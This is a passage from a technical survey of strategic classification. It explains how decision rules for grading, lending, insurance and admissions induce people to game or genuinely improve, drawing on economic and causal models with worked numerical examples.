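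If p is 1, no monotone rule keeps both kinds of student honest. A student who can fake homework gets 4 on the test and 1 on the homework by studying for one unit. If she spends half the unit cheating, she gets 2 and 5. Both scores are higher than those of an honest student of the other kind, who gets 1 and 4, so a monotone rule that keeps the first student honest must rank (4, 1) above (1, 4). By the same argument, keeping the other student honest requires the reverse ranking.

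Alon and colleagues also construct cases, with any number of student types, in which a nonlinear rule keeps every type honest but no linear rule keeps more than one honest. Nonlinear rules are harder to find, though. When the number of features is fixed, an efficient algorithm can find the linear rule that keeps the most types honest, whereas the same problem for monotone rules is NP-complete.

The theorem also assumes linear costs, meaning that each unit of effort costs the same. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, study users who want to pass a threshold and find that their behaviour differs sharply when costs are not linear. In the classroom example, suppose a student's cost is the square root of the sum of her squared efforts, so that spreading effort over several actions costs less than concentrating it.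 She then divides her effort in proportion to what each action earns. Studying earns 2, and cheating and copying earn 3w and 3(1 − w), which add up to 3. The student therefore spends 40% of her effort on studying and 60% on dishonesty, whatever weights the teacher chooses. With linear costs, the teacher could have chosen weights that led the student to spend all her effort on studying.

Hiding the weights helps little. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that people can learn about a rule from its decisions, and that secrecy benefits insiders. Efthymiou and colleagues find that users who are unsure of the rule favour features they expect to matter more and whose importance they are more certain of. These may not be the features the institution wants them to work on.

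### Multitask incentives in economics

Economists studied this problem well before computer scientists did, mostly as a question about pay. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite a 1975 paper by Steven Kerr for a list of cases, and its title, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, describes the classroom problem rather well. The standard formal treatment is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test, and thought a fixed wage would be better.

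In the model, a worker chooses how much effort t to put into each task, at a personal cost C(t). The employer gains B(t), which nobody may be able to measure, and sees noisy signals of the effort. If the wage is a fixed sum plus a rate of pay w for each signal, the combined surplus of the two sides is

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r wᵀΣw

where r is the worker's aversion to risk and Σ describes the size of the measurement errors and how they are correlated. The last term is the cost of making someone's income depend on noise. The worker chooses t by looking only at pay and personal cost. If that cost depends only on total effort, attention goes to whichever task pays most for a little more of it. Pay for measurable tasks then draws attention away from those that nobody can measure.

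Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when some tasks can be measured well and workers respond strongly to incentives. The case for rewarding any one duty weakens as a worker's other duties become harder to measure. They also suggest dividing the tasks between workers. If one teacher takes basic skills and another takes higher-order thinking, the school can pay the first by results without harming the teaching of higher-order thinking.

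Kleinberg and Raghavan's model has no counterpart to the fixed wage. A rule that gives everyone the same score isn't monotone in their sense, and a user who faced one would have no reason to do anything. A fixed wage makes sense only if teachers still teach when nobody pays them by results. Which model is the better guide depends on whether people have their own reasons for doing good work. The models differ most on work that raises no feature. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, such work has a substitutability of zero, since a user can skip it without lowering any feature, and no monotone rule will make her do it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker on a fixed wage may still put effort into it, which is why the fixed wage can be the best contract.

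### Quality that is only partly visible

*Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list of acceptable actions with a measure of quality. A user's true quality is a weighted sum of all her features, w_f · x, minus a constant, where w_f has length 1. The institution sees only some of these features and aims to maximize average quality after users respond. Changing her features costs a user c times the straight-line distance she moves.

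The best linear rule follows the projection of w_f onto the visible features, which keeps the true weights on those features and drops the rest. Users move in the direction w_g that the rule rewards, because any other route would take more effort. Each unit of movement raises their quality by w_g · w_f, and the projection makes this product larger than any other visible direction does. For example, if quality depends equally on persistence, writing and mathematics, and a college can't observe persistence, it should weight writing and mathematics equally. A unit of movement then raises quality by 0.82, compared with 1 if persistence were visible.

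The weights depend on which features raise quality when users change them, rather than on which features predict it. If buying books does nothing for a child, the number of books at home gets a weight of zero, even if it predicted success well in the old data. The theorem identifies only which direction to reward. It can't be used to predict how much users will improve, because with linear rewards and linear costs they either stay where they are or move without limit.

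For rules with a pass mark, the projection can be a poor choice. The following numbers illustrate an example from Haghtalab and colleagues. Everyone starts with persistence and writing at 0, mathematics is spread evenly from −10 to 10, and nobody will move by more than 1 unit. If a test weights writing and mathematics equally, at best 7% of people are close enough to passing to make the effort, and average quality rises by 0.03. If a test measures writing alone and has a pass mark of 1, everybody starts exactly 1 unit short. Assuming people make an effort that is only just worth it, they all improve, and average quality rises by 0.58. The writing test rewards a worse direction, but people make about 28 times as much effort, so quality still rises twenty times as much. The best pass-mark rule therefore depends on where people start, and it is difficult to find. Haghtalab and colleagues give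 an efficient algorithm that achieves roughly a quarter of the best possible gain, provided the population is spread smoothly and the institution has a tool for finding dense regions in its data.

In this model, an invisible feature never gets worse. For example, a student who improves her writing does not become less persistent, because she moves only in the direction that the rule rewards. This assumption rules out the harm that opponents of test-based pay feared, which was that time spent on tested skills would be taken from everything else. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022), in *Setting Fair Incentives to Maximize Improvement*, go further and assume that every response is a real gain in skill. The remaining problem is where to set the targets. Adding a target can reduce total improvement, because people who would have aimed for a more distant one stop at the nearer one.

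### Where the rates and the preferences come from

All these rules need information that an institution may not have. Kleinberg and Raghavan call it an important assumption that the institution knows how effort turns into features. A teacher can't easily check this from the scores. If a unit of studying adds 2 points to each of two scores, and a unit of cheating or copying adds 3 points to only one of them, cheating to the first and copying to the second, a student with 15 on both may have studied for 7.5 units or spent 10 units on dishonesty. If the teacher believes that studying adds 2 points when it really adds 1.4, she will choose equal weights and expect honest work, but no monotone rule can produce it. Haghtalab and colleagues likewise assume that the institution knows the true quality function, including the weights on features it never sees.

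Zuo (2024), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, shows how an employer could learn part of this from data. The employer doesn't know the vector θ of what each task is worth. If scaling all of a worker's efforts by a factor ρ multiplies their cost by ρ to the power k, the best rates of pay are θ/k, so with quadratic costs the employer should pay half of what each task is worth. Estimating θ by regressing profits on the measured signals gives biased estimates, because the signals are noisy measures of effort. Zuo instead uses past variation in the contracts, because rates of pay affect what workers do but are unrelated to the measurement errors.

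The method requires each signal to equal the true effort on average, so measurement error can be large but can't be biased. This assumption excludes tests on which students cheat, which are the kind of proxy that makes the classroom example interesting.

The institution's preferences also matter. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe an evaluator with an opinion about which effort is valuable, and they quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests hope for three of them: working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. Cheating is at the other end, and teachers could reasonably disagree about the three in between, which are reallocation, alignment and coaching. In a medical example from Efthymiou and colleagues, statins and a better diet both lower cholesterol and with it the risk of heart disease. Neither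 is gaming in the causal sense, but a doctor may still prefer the diet.

The mathematics works for any action the evaluator wants to encourage and can't show whether that action is the right one. In the original classroom example, where studying adds 2 points to each score, an evaluator could enter cheating on the test as the desired action. The algorithm would find weights that encourage it, for instance by basing the whole grade on the test.

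## Whether a response changes the outcome

An evaluator who must choose which effort to encourage could simply encourage whatever improves the outcome. The standard game can't express this, because its labels are fixed. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, replace the fixed label with a function:

y(x′, u)

This is the outcome of a user who ends up with features x′, given circumstances u that the institution can't observe, such as her health or her family's wealth. Her response changes x to x′ and leaves u as it was. The strategic error becomes

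Pr[ h(Δ(x)) ≠ y(Δ(x), u) ]

If no feature affects the outcome, y(x′, u) depends only on u, and the formula gives the strategic error of the standard game.

### An applicant who is one point short

Suppose a lender gives applicants points for savings and for credit cards, and accepts anyone with at least 10 points in total. Savings help people repay, but credit cards don't. People with more cards repaid more often in the old data because banks had offered cards to people with steady jobs. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and each point she adds costs her 0.5 through savings or 0.25 through cards.

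One applicant has 5 points for savings and 4 for cards. She will repay if her savings points plus u total at least 6. Her u is 0, so she would default with her current savings. She opens another card for 0.25, gets the loan and defaults.

Now suppose the lender ignores cards and accepts anyone with at least 6 points for savings. The applicant is still one point short, but she can gain that point only by saving more. She does so at a cost of 0.5, gets the loan and repays it.

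| The lender counts | Her response | Her cost | Wrong decision if the label is fixed? | Wrong decision if the label is y(x′, u)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings and cards | Opens a card | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Savings only | Saves more | 0.5 | Yes | No |

If the label is fixed, both rules look equally bad, because the applicant started out as a defaulter and gets the loan under either one. The rules differ only when her response can change whether she defaults. She prefers the rule she can game, because it gets her the loan more easily.

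The lender could also keep counting cards but give them less weight. The applicant looks for the easiest way to make up her shortfall, so she will save if a savings point counts for more than twice as much as a card point. Rewarding savings doesn't always prevent default. If her u were −1, she would save up to 6 points, get the loan and still default.

### Gaming and improvement in a causal graph

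Miller and colleagues define gaming and improvement with a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and contains no loops. If someone sets a variable to a new value, the only other variables that can change are its direct and indirect effects. The prediction is also a variable in the graph, with an arrow to it from each feature that the rule uses.

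Their running example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing teaches people to program, an applicant who contributes more becomes a better programmer. If skill just makes people more likely to contribute, extra contributions change the company's prediction but not the applicant's skill. Past data may look the same in both cases.

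The improvement that a rule h brings about is the average outcome after users respond, minus the average outcome before:

I(h) = E[ y(Δ(x), u) ] − E[ y(x, u) ]

The rule incentivises improvement if I(h) is above zero, and gaming otherwise. Because I(h) is an average over everyone, this definition has some odd results. A lender whose rule turns 2% of applicants from defaulters into repayers incentivises improvement, even if another 30% only open credit cards. A rule that nobody responds to counts as incentivising gaming, and so does one that makes people's outcomes worse. Miller and colleagues also define I separately for users who share the same features x, which shows who improves.

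A rule can reward only a non-causal feature and still incentivise improvement. Miller and colleagues construct an example in which X causes Y, Y causes Z, and the institution rewards only Z. For instance, practice (X) might build skill (Y), which raises a test score (Z). Suppose that raising practice by a and the test score by b costs a user a² − ab + ½b². The middle term lowers the cost of raising both together. If she raised only her score, she would raise it by 1, for a net gain of 0.5. Her best response is to raise practice by 1 and the score by 2, which gives her a net gain of 1 and also raises her skill by 1. Similarly, grades in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom got students to improve when studying was the best way to raise a grade. An institution therefore has to know both the causal structure and users' costs to predict whether they will improve.

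### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Ordinary data often show which variables are directly linked without showing which one causes the other. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who could always design a rule that incentivises improvement could also find the direction of every causal link. In their proof, they assume a solver that takes the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, along with a cost function. The solver returns a rule h with I(h) above zero, or reports failure if there is none.

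1. Pick two linked variables, A and B. Treat B as the outcome and all the other variables as features, and add an exact copy of A to the features.
2. Invent a cost function that makes it free to change A, and makes any other change cost more than a decision could be worth. Users will then change A or nothing.
3. Ask the solver for a rule that improves B.
4. If B causes A, changing A can't affect B, because the graph would then contain a loop. No rule can improve B, so the solver reports failure.
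5. If A causes B, some change to A raises B on average. A rule that accepts only users who make that change will improve B, so the solver must return a rule.

The copy matters because the right change may depend on where a user started. After she changes A, the copy still shows A's original value, because changing the copy would cost too much. Repeating the procedure for every linked pair, with one solver call per pair, gives the directions of all the arrows.

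The last step assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. This holds in a broad class of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It fails, for example, if B equals A multiplied by noise that averages zero, because changing A makes B more or less variable but leaves its average at zero.

Miller and colleagues say that these are not hardness results as such. The only barrier is the familiar problem that observational data generally can't determine the direction of every causal arrow. The theorem also concerns a solver that works for every cost function, including the artificial ones in the proof. A real lender faces one set of costs and needs only one good rule. It could find one by luck, but it couldn't tell that the rule was good without knowing how responses affect repayment. The papers on effort in the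 previous section avoid the problem by assuming that the institution already knows this.

### Claims about the outcome in a cost function

A cost function looks like a list of prices, with nothing in it about outcomes. But Miller and colleagues find that three earlier papers assume costs that rise with a user's qualification. Translated into causal terms, these costs satisfy two conditions, and Miller and colleagues call a cost function that meets both outcome-monotonic:

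- A change is free if it doesn't raise the user's expected outcome, and only then.
- One change costs at least as much as another if it raises the expected outcome at least as much, and only then.

Anyone who can construct such a cost function can again find the direction of a causal arrow between A and B. They treat B as the outcome, let users change only A, and construct the cost function. If B causes A, no change to A can raise B, so every change has zero cost. If A causes B, at least one change has a positive cost.

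Even a single cost function can reveal a lot about which features are causal. If the outcome is a weighted sum of the causal features plus noise, it's enough to check the function's values for raising and lowering each feature by one point. Here is what those values might be for a lender.

| Feature | Price of a point more | Price of a point less | Implied effect on repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.5 | 0 | Positive |
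| Other debts | 0 | 0.5 | Negative |
| Credit cards | 0 | 0 | None |

The last column follows from the other two, so nobody could fill it in without first deciding what makes people repay. The effort a change takes in practice needn't follow this pattern. Opening a credit card takes some effort even if it does nothing for solvency, while setting up an automatic payment takes almost none and might prevent a default.

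Outcome-monotonic costs also fit badly with a fixed label. They imply that a user who incurs a cost to change her features has raised her expected outcome, which a fixed label rules out. Treating qualification as a statistical association could avoid the contradiction, and two of the three papers do measure it by the probability of a good outcome given the features. But the costs would then depend only on how qualified a user looks, and it's hard to see why looking more qualified should always cost more when an applicant could do it with a few credit cards.

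### Learning causes from responses

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies to data from before anyone responded, and that active intervention can reveal the directions such data do not determine. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, point out that an institution intervenes every time it publishes a rule. It can try several rules and observe how users respond to each and whether their outcomes change.

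Their method for raising users' average outcome, one of three objectives they consider, needs one more round than there are visible features. The institution first publishes a rule that rewards nothing, and it records the average outcome. It then publishes one rule for each visible feature, rewarding only that feature, and records how much the average outcome changes from the first round. The best linear rule has weights proportional to these changes. The institution can also run all the rounds at once on separate groups of users.

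Shavit and colleagues give a toy example in which a car insurer knows whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan or has a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively she drives. Only the licence and defensive driving reduce accident costs, each by 1 per unit. A customer who buys a new car drives more defensively to protect it, which adds 2 units of defensive driving. A customer who learns to ride a motorcycle gets the licence but becomes a thrill-seeker, which removes 2 units of defensive driving. With these numbers, the trial rounds would give the following results.

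| Rule rewards | Response | Change in the outcome | Effect of the feature itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | Buys a car and drives more defensively | +2 | 0 |
| Driving a minivan | None | 0 | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | Learns to ride and drives less defensively | −1 | +1 |

The insurer should therefore reward car ownership, which has no effect by itself, and penalise motorcycle licences, which by themselves make people safer. Some of the gain comes from customers unlearning how to ride, which a linear model allows. The insurer doesn't need to know what actions customers can take, or even that defensive driving matters, but it also doesn't learn which features are causal. To estimate each feature's own effect, Shavit and colleagues require that the institution can see every feature that affects the outcome, and that users' actions can move the features in every direction.

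Both procedures assume that outcomes are linear in the features, that the cost of effort is quadratic, and that new users arrive in every round. They are practical only if outcomes follow soon after decisions, because the decision-maker has to wait for the results of each new rule. Some trial rules also do harm. In the example, the insurer learns that it shouldn't reward motorcycle licences because a trial rule that rewards them makes a group of customers drive worse.

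*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) shows that an institution may be able to use its past decision rules to learn how features affect outcomes. In the paper's example, a university predicts applicants' college grades from their SAT scores and high-school grades. An applicant's background affects both predictors and her college grades, so an ordinary regression mixes up the predictors' effects with the effect of her background.

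Economists handle this kind of problem with an instrument, a variable that shifts the features for reasons unrelated to people's backgrounds. Harris and colleagues use the rule itself. It must satisfy three conditions:

- It changes users' features.
- It affects their outcomes only through those features.
- It is independent of their unobserved circumstances.

Suppose a university gives more weight to the SAT, and applicants' average score rises by 40 points while their later college grades stay the same. The extra SAT points evidently had no effect on grades, even if students with higher scores got better college grades in every year. With one feature, the estimated effect is the change in the average outcome divided by the change in the average feature. With several features, the institution runs two regressions. One estimates a matrix Ω of how much each feature rises when the weight on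 each feature rises, and the other estimates a vector λ of how much the outcome rises when each weight rises. The estimated effects are Ω⁻¹λ.

This works only if the rules vary. If the institution draws each weight at random with variance σ², the error of the estimate after T users is proportional to 1/(σ²√T), so halving the variance quadruples the number of users needed for the same accuracy. An institution that finds it unfair to judge people by random rules can keep σ² small, but it will learn more slowly.

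Harris and colleagues tested the method on data based on the records of 1,000 real students. They set the true effect of the SAT to zero and simulated applicants from advantaged and disadvantaged backgrounds. Ordinary regression estimated that 100 more SAT points raised college grades by about 0.05 grade points, regardless of the amount of data. The instrumental estimate approached zero over 5,000 rounds. The theory requires applicants to know the rule fully and respond rationally at a quadratic cost, and the outcome to be linear in the features. The simulation met all these conditions, so it confirms that the formula works but gives no evidence about real applicants. Harris and colleagues say that an institution should check how its own users behave before it relies on the estimates.

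The car insurance example violates the second condition, because rewarding a licence also changes how defensively people drive. The instrumental method would estimate the effect of a licence at −1, although a licence's own effect is +1. The −1 does correctly estimate what happens when the insurer rewards licences. Harris and colleagues therefore assume that users can't change their unobserved circumstances. They suggest that this assumption fits university admissions, where the hidden factor is family background, better than car insurance. The third condition could also fail in practice, for instance if a university changes its weights because it expects a weaker group of applicants.

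*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) describes an institution that eventually recovers the true effects without deliberate experiments. It keeps refitting an ordinary regression to new batches of users who have responded to its latest rule. If two features always went together in the old data, no regression could separate their effects, but users who change only one of them make it possible. The method relies on the assumption that no hidden circumstances influence both the features and the outcome. With such influences, repeated regression would have the same bias as in the SAT example.

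Shavit et al. and Harris et al. also assume that the institution observes everyone's outcome. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it would have less data to learn from.

### Two distribution shifts

An institution that only wants accurate decisions still has to know which features are causal. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, note that most work on causal effects studies how to improve outcomes. For prediction, any change in the outcome can cause errors, even an improvement. They divide the observed features into causal ones and "correlative" ones, which carry information about u but don't affect the outcome. Responses shift the data differently depending on which kind of feature changes.

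If the rule uses only correlative features, responding to it doesn't change a user's outcome. This is the standard game. A user who moves from x to x′ keeps her old label, so the users at x′ become a mixture of everyone who moved there. Both the distribution of features and the relation between features and labels change, as they did at a score of 6 in the first loan example. The institution can predict this shift from the old data alone, as long as it knows how users respond.

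Now suppose the rule uses only causal features, and u is independent of them. For example, a borrower repays if her savings points plus u come to at least 6, and u is +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever her savings. Half of the people with 6 points repay. If the lender sets a threshold of 6, applicants with 4 or 5 points save until they have 6, and half of them repay. Many more people now have 6 points, but the repayment rate among them is the same as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It is easier to handle, but users may move to feature values for which the institution has little or no data.

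The independence of u matters a lot here. If everyone who starts below 6 has a u of −1, none of those who save up to 6 will repay, so the old relation between savings and repayment no longer holds, even though savings affect repayment.

A rule that uses both kinds of feature is subject to a mixture of the two shifts. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's algorithm estimates the outcome function from the old data, using the correlative features as a stand-in for u, and trains the rule on the labels it predicts users will have after they respond. Over several rounds it adds data from users who have responded, and it can steer users towards regions where it has little data. In one synthetic test, the algorithm stayed at 50% accuracy without this exploration and reached 100% with it.

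Horowitz and Rosenfeld also tested their causal algorithm on real features from card-fraud and spam datasets, with simulated responses and labels generated by a fitted function. Without exploration, it classified 86.6% of the card-fraud cases correctly, compared with 78.4% for a method that anticipated responses but assumed labels stayed fixed. For the spam data, they altered one causal feature so that it helped within the range of the old data and did harm beyond it. The fixed-label method pushed users into the harmful range and turned 7.2% of them from positive to negative. Its accuracy appeared to be 91.2% when labels were assumed fixed, but was actually 84.0%. The causal algorithm reached 92.4%. Because Horowitz and Rosenfeld designed the outcome function themselves, these results don't show how often such errors occur in practice, but they do show that an institution can miss its own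 errors when it assumes labels are fixed.

All of this requires a correct list of causal features. When Horowitz and Rosenfeld deliberately assigned some features to the wrong kind, accuracy fell slowly, and it stayed at or above that of the fixed-label method even when every assignment was wrong.

### Zero error with causal features

Under certain conditions a rule that uses only causal features makes no errors at all. Góis and colleagues consider outcomes that depend on causal features and u, while a third kind of variable, the spurious features, only reflects u. For some values of the causal features, the outcome could go either way depending on u. They call these values the ambiguous region. Their theorem assumes the following:

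- The outcome has no randomness once the causal features and u are fixed. It is positive if a continuous score reaches zero.
- Each causal feature pushes the score in one direction only, and the direction is the same for every u.
- From any point in the ambiguous region, a change of limited size leads to a positive outcome whatever u is.
- Users know the rule, and the cost of a change is the distance moved.

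Then there is a rule based only on causal features that has zero strategic error whenever acceptance is worth enough to users. In the proof, the boundary is the upper edge of the ambiguous region. Users already beyond it have a positive outcome whatever their u, and the rule accepts them. Users in the ambiguous region all gain enough from acceptance to justify moving up to the boundary, where their outcome becomes positive too. Users below the region have a negative outcome. They either stay there and the rule correctly rejects them, or they move up to the boundary and their outcome becomes positive.

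In an example from Góis and colleagues, a causal feature is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1, and u is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The outcome is positive if the causal feature plus half of u is at least 0, so the ambiguous region runs from −0.5 to 0. The institution sets its threshold at 0. If users are willing to move by 0.5, everyone above −0.5 is accepted and has a positive outcome. The rule therefore accepts 75% of users and makes no errors.

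If users become willing to move further, the error stays at zero because everyone who reaches the threshold really improves. In the standard game, the institution would have to raise its threshold. If users are willing to move only a smaller distance δ, the rule wrongly rejects some users with u = 1, and its error is (0.5 − δ)/4. At δ = 0.2 the error is 7.5%, and the best linear rule also uses the spurious feature. At δ = 1/3 the best linear rule switches abruptly to the causal feature alone, even though its error is still about 4%.

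The threshold has to be in the right place. Suppose users are willing to move by 0.5 and the institution sets the threshold at −0.01 instead of 0. Everyone who moves stops at −0.01, so those with u = 0 fall just short of a positive outcome, and the error rises from zero to almost 13%. A threshold of 0.01 gives an error of 0.25%. The theorem guarantees that a perfect rule exists, but the institution can find it only by knowing where the ambiguous region ends, which is again knowledge about what causes the outcome.

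Each assumption fails in some ordinary situation. The altered spam feature doesn't always push in one direction, as the analysis requires, because more of it helps up to a point and then hurts. If u can outweigh any amount of the causal features, as a serious illness could for a borrower with any income, no point is safe and the ambiguous region has no upper edge. Góis and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that their analysis assumes the ambiguous region is bounded and that an acceptable effort gets people out of it.

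Outcomes may also be partly random, in which case no rule can predict them perfectly. Góis and colleagues compare rules trained on old data by their cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most. The loss of the best causal rule has an upper limit, because the relation it relies on stays the same when users respond. A rule that uses all the features has no such limit, since users can change the spurious ones until their relation to the outcome is quite different. But a causal rule loses the information in the spurious features. In simulations, the rule with all the features did slightly better than the causal rule when spurious features were hard to change, and much worse when they were easy to change.

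The theorem also treats a change in a causal feature as a real change in the user's situation. An applicant who inflates the income on her form changes the feature the lender sees without changing what she can repay. Reported income is a proxy for actual income, which is the causal feature. A rule that uses only "causal" features is therefore safe from gaming only if the institution measures the causes themselves.

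## What the institution chooses to optimise

Even a lender that measures the causes of repayment correctly has to decide what its rule should achieve. Most papers use accuracy as the objective. In the first loan example, where a higher score did not improve solvency, only a threshold of 8 maximised accuracy. If a higher score does improve solvency, more than one threshold maximises accuracy.

Suppose the scores and costs are the same as in that example, where nobody adds more than 2 points, but an applicant now repays if her score is at least 6 after she responds to the threshold. With a threshold of 6, everyone who starts between 4 and 6 raises their score to 6, gets a loan and repays it.

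| Threshold | Accepted, repay | Accepted, default | Refused, would repay | Became able to repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 7 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 8 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 30% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Thresholds of 6 and 8 both have zero error, but 60% of applicants receive and repay a loan when the threshold is 6, compared with 40% when it is 8. Applicants spend an average of 0.1 in both cases.

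A little algebra shows why accuracy misses the difference. A correct refusal is an applicant who would default and doesn't get a loan, so

accuracy = good loans − bad loans + applicants who would default

where each term is a share of all applicants, counted after they respond. If labels are fixed, the last term is a constant, and maximising accuracy is the same as maximising good loans minus bad ones. If applicants can improve, the last term shrinks as they do. Turning a defaulter into a borrower who repays adds a good loan and removes a correct refusal, and accuracy stays where it was.

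A lender that cares only about accuracy has a reason to be strict. At a threshold of 5.9, every applicant who moves stops just short of the level at which they would repay, and the error is 21%, whereas setting the threshold 0.1 away from 8 causes an error of at most 1%.

### Three objectives for a car insurer

Shavit and colleagues distinguish three things an institution might want from a linear prediction. A user's outcome is w*·x′ plus noise, where x′ is her features after she responds and w* is the true effects of all the features, including hidden ones. The institution predicts w·x′, where w is its weights (zero on features it can't see).

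| Objective | Formula | Who might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise outcomes | Maximise E[ w*·x′ ] | A teacher who wants students to learn |
| Predict outcomes | Minimise E[ (w*·x′ + noise − w·x′)² ] | An insurer that sets prices by expected cost |
| Estimate effects | Minimise the length of w − w* on visible features | An institution that plans other interventions |

An institution that optimises for outcomes must limit the length of w, because larger weights would always induce more effort. Shavit and colleagues set the limit at 1.

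Users choose how much of each action to take, at a quadratic cost. Each column of a matrix M gives the effect of one unit of an action on the features, and users respond to weights w by moving from x to x + MMᵀw. The weights that raise outcomes most are then proportional to the visible part of MMᵀw*. If users' changes are uncorrelated with their starting features, the prediction error splits into two parts. The first is the error on the original features, which is small if the rule uses whatever correlates with the outcome. The second is the error in predicting how the responses change outcomes.

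In the car insurance example from the previous section, buying a car makes a customer drive more defensively and learning to ride a motorcycle makes her more reckless. To see how far apart the objectives are, suppose half of the customers respond to the rule and the insurer can add a constant to correct its average prediction. All features start with a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, except that driving a minivan has a correlation of 0.6 with defensive driving. The outcome is safety, so higher is better.

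| Objective | Weights on car, minivan, licence | Average change in safety | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise outcomes | 0.89, 0, −0.45 | +1.12 | 4.28 |
| Predict outcomes | 0.24, 0.60, 0.64 | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Estimate effects | 0, 0, 1 | −0.50 | 2.00 |

The most accurate rule makes customers slightly less safe. It gives minivans a large weight because careful parents drive them, although nobody becomes safer by buying one. The rule that improves safety the most makes the least accurate predictions. The rule with the correct causal weights encourages people to learn to ride, and average safety falls by half a unit. None of the three objectives includes what customers spend on responding to the rule.

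Hidden features cause much of this conflict. If the institution sees every feature, w* gives the best predictions and the correct effects. Shavit and colleagues say it also produces the best outcomes, but by their formula it generally doesn't. For example, if two features are equally valuable and a unit of effort moves one twice as far, the rule that raises outcomes most gives that feature four times the weight of the other.

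An institution can also minimise a weighted sum of prediction error and lost outcomes. Prediction error is hard to minimise in general, because it is a fourth-degree function of the weights and can have many local minima. Shavit and colleagues show how to do it when the best rule for people who don't respond overestimates what responses will achieve. The insurer meets this condition, because that rule would give a motorcycle licence a weight of 1. It would therefore predict that new riders become 1 unit safer, when they actually become 1 unit less safe.

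### Thresholds when outcomes follow features

Shrivastava and colleagues keep accuracy as the goal but measure it against people's outcomes after they change their features. They write η(x) for the probability that a person with features x has a good outcome, and assume that this probability also applies to people who changed their features to x. η(x) depends on a weighted sum of the features, with no negative weights, and never falls as that sum rises. Each feature has a fixed cost per point of increase, and decreases have no cost.

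With one feature and a strictly increasing η, they prove that

θ* ≤ θ_Imp ≤ θ_s

θ* is the best threshold if nobody responds, θ_s is the best one when responses leave labels fixed, and θ_Imp is the best one when responses change outcomes. In the loan example, θ* is 6 and θ_s is 8. θ_Imp depends on the shape of η, the probability of repayment at each score, and need not be well below 8. Suppose η rises in a straight line, from 0 at a score of 0 to 50% at 6 and 83% at 10. Then θ_Imp is exactly 8, so the most accurate lender is as strict as one that thinks all responses are gaming, even though every extra point makes an applicant more likely to repay. If η is instead a logistic curve that passes 50% at a score of 6, and the odds of repayment multiply by about 2.7 with each point, θ_Imp is 7.68.

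The ordering holds for one feature only. For any number of features, Shrivastava and colleagues prove that the best rule against gaming makes no more errors, measured at the new features, than the best rule for people who don't respond. They conclude that an institution that can't learn η can always safely use the rule against gaming. The rule is safe for accuracy, but it can reduce good lending. In the loan example with a sharp cut-off at 6, both rules have zero error, yet a lender that followed this advice would make a third fewer loans, and all the loans it gave up would have been good.

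The assumption about η also rules out gaming in the causal sense, since a response never worsens a person's prospects and usually improves them. If people with more credit cards repaid more often in the old data, then in the model, opening a card makes a person more likely to repay.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested a training method based on this model on four real datasets and a synthetic one, with simulated responses and outcomes drawn from a fitted η. On US census income data, the error was 40.6% for an ordinary linear classifier, 19.5% for a method designed to resist gaming, and 6.4% for their own method. Their method also led 2,310 people to improve, compared with 1,330 and 725 for the other two.

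On two of the five datasets, however, the rule with the fewest errors didn't produce the most improvement. On Adult, an older income dataset, the ordinary classifier led 153 people to improve, more than any other method, but had an error of 62.4%. The method designed against gaming had the lowest error, 15.5%, and led 128 people to improve. On the synthetic data, the new method had an error of 6.3% and 192 improvements, while a rival method had 8.1% and 238. These counts rely on the assumption that people who move really acquire the prospects η assigns them.

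### Users who can both game and improve

*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) separates the two kinds of response by dividing the features into improvement features and gaming features. A user's true qualification depends on the new values of her improvement features and the original values of her gaming features, but the institution sees only the new values of both. Its objective is to accept as many qualified users as possible without accepting anyone unqualified. This objective does distinguish the two thresholds in the loan example, and 6 is the better one.

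If real improvement is the cheapest way to meet the true standard, the institution can do no better than publish that standard. The difficulty arises when gaming is cheaper. Suppose a point of savings costs 0.5 and a point of credit cards 0.25, and an applicant is qualified if her savings and the cards she started with total at least 6 points. A loan is worth 1, so she is willing to buy up to 4 points of cards to get one. The standard remedy raises the required total to 10, which accepts everyone who was qualified at the start and refuses everyone else.

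An alternative rule counts a card point as half a savings point and requires a total of 6. Qualifying by saving then takes the same effort as qualifying by opening cards, and the model assumes that users choose improvement, in this case saving, when the effort is equal.

| Savings and cards at the start | Qualified at the start? | Total of at least 10 | Savings plus half of cards at least 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
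| 4 and 1 | No | Refused | Saves 1.5 points, qualifies and is accepted |
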